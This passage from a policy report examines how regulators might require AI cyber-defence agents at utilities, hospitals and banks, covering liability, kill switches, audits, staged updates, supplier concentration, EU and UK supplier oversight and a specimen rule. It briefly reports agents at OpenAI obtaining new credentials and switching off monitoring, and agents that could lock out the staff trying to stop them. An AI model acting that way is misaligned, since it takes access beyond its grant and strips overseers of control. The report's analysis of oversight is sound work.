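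The supplier knows the product best, but its contract may limit its liability. When Delta Air Lines blamed CrowdStrike for $500 million of losses in the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, alleging gross negligence among other things, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of its claims go ahead. A small utility probably can't afford such a lawsuit, and it has little power to negotiate a higher cap when the law requires it to buy from some supplier.

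The model's developer usually has a contract with the supplier but not with the utility. An investigator would need logs from all three companies to find out whether the model, the supplier's instructions or the utility's settings caused a mistake.

European law will make some claims easier. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. A patient hurt when an agent disconnected a hospital monitor could claim against the supplier, and possibly against the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. However, only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so the factory could not use it to recover its lost income.

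The directive also excuses a manufacturer whose product was defective because it complied with legal requirements. A rule that only required the use of an agent would not give the supplier this excuse. But if a regulator required every agent to isolate servers at the same threshold, as Germany once required solar inverters to disconnect at 50.2 hertz, the supplier could use it. The patient might then have nobody to claim from except the hospital.

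### Switching off a required agent

An operator needs to be able to stop an agent that is isolating healthy machines, even when the law requires the agent. Whether the operator may do so depends on how the regulator wrote the rule. If the rule requires an outcome, the operator can switch the agent off and meet the target some other way. New York's EDR rule also allows equivalent controls, but they need written approval, which is hard to get during an outage.

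Lee's account of Singapore's code doesn't mention a right to suspend the required detection tool. An operator in trouble would probably switch it off and explain later, and most regulators probably wouldn't punish a sensible decision. But a junior employee alone at night can't count on that leniency, and may leave a faulty tool running for fear of breaking the law. Airlines have clearer rules: aviation authorities generally let an aircraft with a broken collision-avoidance system (TCAS) keep flying for a limited number of days, so the crew doesn't have to choose between grounding the flight and breaking the law.

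Clause 5.9 of the RBI's advisory includes fallback arrangements and human override, but people who are allowed to stop an agent also need a way to do it. In July 2024, many computers running CrowdStrike's software crashed before anyone could switch the software off. An agent that has disabled staff accounts could also lock out the people who need to stop it.

A switch that is too easy to use creates another risk, because an intruder will look for it first. The utility might keep the switch on a separate system or require two people to use it together. The two-person requirement is hard to meet at night if the IT department has only two employees.

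### What an inspector would need to see

A regulator that requires agents also has to find out whether they work, and it won't learn much from records alone. The hospital group's agent judges 3,000 alerts a day, or about 1.1 million a year. An inspector who spends ten minutes on each alert can review 240 in a 40-hour week. If the agent wrongly closes one alert in 1,000, an inspector who reviews 240 alerts chosen at random has about a 21% chance (1 − 0.999²⁴⁰) of finding at least one mistake.

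Approval records can mislead an inspector too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A log showing that a named person approved 97% of the agent's requests could mean that the agent was excellent or that the person had stopped reading the requests. To tell the difference, the inspector would have to plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and see whether anyone refused them.

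Such tests require access that the operator may not be able to grant. KPMG lists limited audit rights and exit arrangements among the risks of ignoring the RBI's clause on outside suppliers. If a bank's contract doesn't let it examine the supplier's model or test a copy of the agent, the bank can't give an examiner that right. The model's developer may also be in another country, outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

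Nobody seems to have publicly assessed whether bank or utility supervisors have the skills for this work. Even the specialists who investigated OpenAI's agents for METR relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and few water regulators have comparable staff. A national cybersecurity agency could test popular agents for several regulators, but it would still need to know how each operator had configured its agent.

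Supervisors may not hear about the failures. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents. These include reporting the incidents, but *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the practices as voluntary. An operator that wrongly isolated its own pumps has good reasons not to report it, particularly if it had switched off an agent that the law required.

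## How a requirement could be written to limit the damage

A regulator that wants operators to stop attacks faster can word the rule in several ways. Some wordings would have prevented or reduced the failures described so far, but none would have prevented all of them. Each also adds costs that small operators are least able to afford.

### Asking for a result

An outcome requirement could make an operator contain an intruder within a set time, by whatever means it chooses. South Korea would probably have benefited from this approach. If the government had made banks refund victims of fraud, instead of requiring security programs, a bank could have had customers confirm each payment on a second device, without installing anything on their computers. New York's exception for equivalent controls gives some of the same freedom within a product requirement.

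A rule that requires certain results needs a way to measure them. HKMA, Hong Kong's banking regulator, is developing a framework to test how well banks respond to a breach and recover from it, and plans to try it at selected banks in late 2026. Such tests cost more than checking whether a bank has bought a product, but they show whether its defences work.

Operators may still all buy the same product, as most companies did in Ukraine. Singapore's planned code for cloud services could also push operators towards the same few providers, though less strongly. It will make operators responsible for safeguards in the cloud, and Lee reports that the government is working with providers including Amazon, Google and Microsoft to write compliance guides. An operator whose provider has no guide would have to work out compliance alone, so switching to one of those three may look easier. A regulator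 can reduce this pressure by publishing its tests for any supplier to use and by avoiding deadlines that only one or two products can meet.

### Staged updates and a way back

A rule could require suppliers to send each update to 1% of computers first, then 10%, then the rest. This would have prevented most of the damage from the CrowdStrike crash. The rule would have to cover every change, including a new AI model or a file of attack patterns like the one that caused that crash. Putting neighbouring hospitals in different rollout groups would also help, because a bad update couldn't then stop both at once.

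Operators also need a way to roll back to the previous version. A useful test would start with a computer that won't boot, like those that CrowdStrike's file disabled, and would also try to remove a change made months earlier, like the fix that led to Microsoft's November outage.

Staging releases delays protection against new attacks, so the rule could allow a faster release in an emergency if the supplier explains the decision to the regulator afterwards. Suppliers would have to do most of this work, and operators have little power to make them do it. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Europe's authorities are under pressure to do more about "poor patching by big tech".

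### What an agent may do alone

India's central bank wants approval gates for agents, and CISA and its partners want a person involved when AI controls machinery. A rule could apply this advice by listing the few actions an agent may take alone, such as disconnecting an office laptop for up to four hours.

The requirement should also limit how many of these actions an agent can take without approval. Suppose a hospital's agent wrongly classifies all 1,000 office computers as infected. If it can disconnect only 20 an hour without approval, staff have time to notice the mistake. But the same limit would slow a correct response. In the earlier example of a fast attack, the agent tried to isolate 200 machines in seven minutes, and it would have needed approval for about 180 of them.

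Permissions outside the agent's control have to enforce these limits, since agents at OpenAI have obtained new credentials and switched off monitoring. The regulator should also let each operator set its own threshold for disconnecting machines, instead of setting one for the whole sector as Germany's 50.2 hertz rule did. An attacker then can't easily make all the operators' agents disconnect machines at once.

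### A fallback that staff have practised

In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls that they knew how to use.

Such skills can fade once software does the work. When Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for a study published in 2014, most could still control the aircraft by hand, even with little recent practice. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without the map display. If the same is true of electricity staff, an exercise should make them work out what has gone wrong as well as operate the switches.

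Exercises are fairly cheap. If a company brought in 20 extra people for eight hours twice a year at $50 an hour, their wages would cost $16,000 a year. The bigger drawback is the risk of disrupting the service, which a company can reduce by running only one substation at a time by hand.

After the November outages, an association of infrastructure operators urged chief executives to identify their most important assets and test how they would recover them (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*). The European Central Bank wants financial firms to plan fallbacks across several AI and cloud suppliers and regions (Paperjam, *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*). HKMA tells banks to make sure the outside companies they rely on for recovery have enough resources. Those resources matter most in a shared failure,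 when all of a supplier's customers need help on the same day.

### Caps on one supplier or model

The 50% cap that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems would not have affected CrowdStrike, which had less than a fifth of the worldwide EDR market. A cap on security software would have to be much lower, or apply to each sector separately, to make a difference.

A cap can also do harm. Suppose 1,000 operators buy defence agents from three suppliers, and the largest serves 600 of them. A 40% cap forces 200 operators to switch to the other two. As in the earlier example, each supplier has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and technicians can repair 100 operators a day. Suppose also that an operator has a 4% yearly chance of a breach with the leading agent and 6% with the others.

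| | Operators per supplier | Largest failure of one supplier | Average outages from supplier failures | Extra breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 600, 200, 200 | 600 operators | 27 operator-days a year | None |
| 40% cap | 400, 300, 300 | 400 operators | 22 operator-days a year | 4 a year |

The cap saves five operator-days of outage a year but causes four more breaches. If each breach stops an operator for more than a day and a quarter, the cap makes outages worse on average. The cap could still be worthwhile if the country could cope with losing 400 operators at once but not 600, or if the other agents were nearly as good. Small operators would probably be the ones to switch, because the leading supplier would rather keep its largest customers.

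The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, takes a softer approach. Before signing a technology contract, a firm must assess whether it would add to concentration, according to *Chapter V*, a guide to the act by the law firm Hannes Snellman. But a bank can judge only its own dependence on a supplier, and can't see whether 50 others are about to sign the same contract. Some firms are under pressure to do more than assess the risk. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports that risk officers and regulators see concentration as a barrier to resilience.

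Running two suppliers inside one organisation is possible but expensive. Form3, a British payments company, runs its services on several clouds, but technology is its main business. For the water utility in the earlier example, a second agent would cost another $200,000 a year, plus perhaps $100,000 for someone who understands both. If the second agent caught about three-quarters of the break-ins that the first one missed, it would save everyone together about $300,000, so it would barely break even. This estimate leaves out the risk that attackers could get in through the second agent. It is usually cheaper for neighbouring operators to choose different agents.

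### Reports that name the supplier and model

Suppose ten hospitals each report that their agent wrongly disconnected one machine. Each report would look minor on its own, but if all ten agents had switched to the same new model that week, the regulator would have a strong clue to the cause. It could then warn other hospitals before their agents made the same mistake.

The EU's financial regulators have already learned from incident reports that outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered in their first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Financial firms also keep registers of their technology contracts. A similar register in South Korea could have shown, before the attack, that more than 20 asset managers relied on GJTec.

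An operator may not know which model its agent uses, so the rule would have to require operators to get this information from their suppliers. The regulator would also have to keep the reports secure, because a list of who runs which agent would help an attacker choose targets. Fear of punishment may keep operators from reporting mistakes, and this is harder to deal with. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976, and the aviation authority generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A regulator could also waive penalties for operators that report their agents' mistakes.

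### An expiry date

Germany's 50.2 hertz rule did little harm while solar power was scarce. A review after three years would have come before Germany had installed most of the panels that made the rule dangerous, and far fewer would have needed new settings. Among current American proposals, Senator Warner's bill comes close to such a review, as it would have each sector's security plan reassessed every two years.

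An expiry date can let a useful rule lapse by neglect, as the American law on sharing threat information did in 2025. It can also come too late, as South Korea's repeal did after nine years. A first term of only three years would make operators less likely to rebuild their systems around an agent, but it might also discourage some suppliers from investing in one.

### Supervising suppliers in the EU

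A single bank can't make Microsoft change how it releases updates, but a regulator that supervises Microsoft directly has a better chance. On 18 November 2025, the EU's three financial authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical under DORA. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities started from financial firms' contract registers, then assessed how important each supplier was and how easily its customers could replace it. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre, network and financial technology companies.

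One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. If a supplier doesn't cooperate, article 35 of DORA allows the authority to impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months (reproduced on the EU law website Springlex, 2022). A supplier with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year takes in €100 million a day, so it would pay up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

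The penalty enforces demands for information, inspections and progress reports, but not the recommendations. If a supplier answers every question and then ignores the advice, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service under article 42, also on Springlex. If the service is a defence agent, such an order could leave many banks without protection on the same day, so an authority would probably hesitate to give it.

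Some risk managers doubt how far EU control reaches over American cloud companies, even though the Dora third-party list includes some of their EU subsidiaries (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

Anthropic and OpenAI were not on the list in early December 2026. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future and that AI companies had shown interest in joining. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that there is no timetable.

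### The British regime

In 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that reliance on a few cloud and other providers could threaten financial stability unless regulators supervised them more directly, according to HM Treasury (2024). This warning led to a 2023 British law that allowed the Treasury to designate "critical third parties". The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, were companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to Wraight (2026).

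British regulators can make binding rules for these companies, while the EU's overseers can only recommend changes. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* describes the rules as setting outcomes. The regulators can also require suppliers to test how they would respond to specified scenarios and to report incidents to regulators and affected customers, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The regulators haven't settled who pays for the supervision. A consultation on recovering the cost runs until 19 January 2027 (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)), and suppliers that have to pay may pass the cost on to customers.

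None of the nine companies designated under the British regime is a specialist AI developer. A committee of MPs had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Outside suppliers' AI is already in 53% of the AI systems that matter most to British financial firms, according to a regulators' survey described in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

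Both regimes cover some AI indirectly, because many firms use AI models through the large cloud companies. But British oversight applies only to what the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* calls "systemic services". Regulators could therefore check that a cloud service stays available without examining how a developer trains or replaces the model behind it. Neither list includes a company that mainly sells security software, such as CrowdStrike.

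Both regimes also leave banks responsible for their own choice of supplier, and they cover only suppliers to the financial sector. A company that sells agents only to hospitals and water utilities would fall outside both. As introduced in 2025, Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulators designate critical suppliers to other essential services.

### A specimen clause

Suppose the electricity regulator of Norland, an invented country, wants its power companies to respond faster to attacks. It supervises the companies but not their software suppliers. It could write:

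1. A company must contain an intruder on its office network within 20 minutes of the first alert, at any hour. The regulator will test this every year without warning.
2. The company may use software, its own staff, a shared security centre or any other means that passes the test.
3. Without a person's approval, software may only disconnect office computers and suspend ordinary users' accounts. It may disconnect at most 5% of office computers an hour, and each action ends after four hours unless a person extends it. Controls that the software cannot change must enforce these limits.
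4. The company may use only security software whose supplier releases every update in stages, including changes of AI model. Twice a year, the company must restore an earlier version on a computer that will not start.
5. Staff may switch the software off if they reasonably believe that it threatens the electricity supply. They must tell the regulator within 24 hours and will face no penalty for the decision.
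6. Twice a year, the company must run at least one substation by hand for eight hours, with its security software switched off there.
7. The company must report its software's supplier and AI model every quarter and after every incident. If one supplier or model serves companies that deliver more than 40% of the country's electricity, the regulator must hold a joint exercise in which it fails.
8. Paragraphs 1 to 6 expire after three years unless the regulator publishes the breaches, outages and mistaken disconnections recorded under them and decides to renew them.

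Paragraph 7 triggers an exercise instead of a cap because a cap could push small companies towards weaker agents. If the exercise shows that the country couldn't cope, the regulator would have a better argument for moving some of the largest companies to other agents, since they can most easily afford to switch.

The 20-minute limit is too long to stop an attacker like the one who took over an American high school in seven minutes. A five-minute limit would stop more attacks, but probably only software could meet it, so in practice the rule would become a product requirement. Even with the 20-minute limit, small companies with no night shift may all come to depend on the same shared centre, though the regulator would at least know about this dependence.

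An attacker could also use the permitted actions against the companies by planting false evidence that leads an agent to disconnect office computers. At 5% an hour, a fifth of them could be offline by the time the first came back, four hours later. An intruder already in the control network would face no automatic response, because paragraph 3 bars agents from acting on computers there without approval.

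Staged updates wouldn't catch a fault that stays hidden for months, and the annual test can include only attacks that someone has thought of. Norland's regulator also has no power over the AI developer. If the developer withdrew its model, every company that relied on it would have to find another way to meet the 20-minute limit, possibly on the same day.
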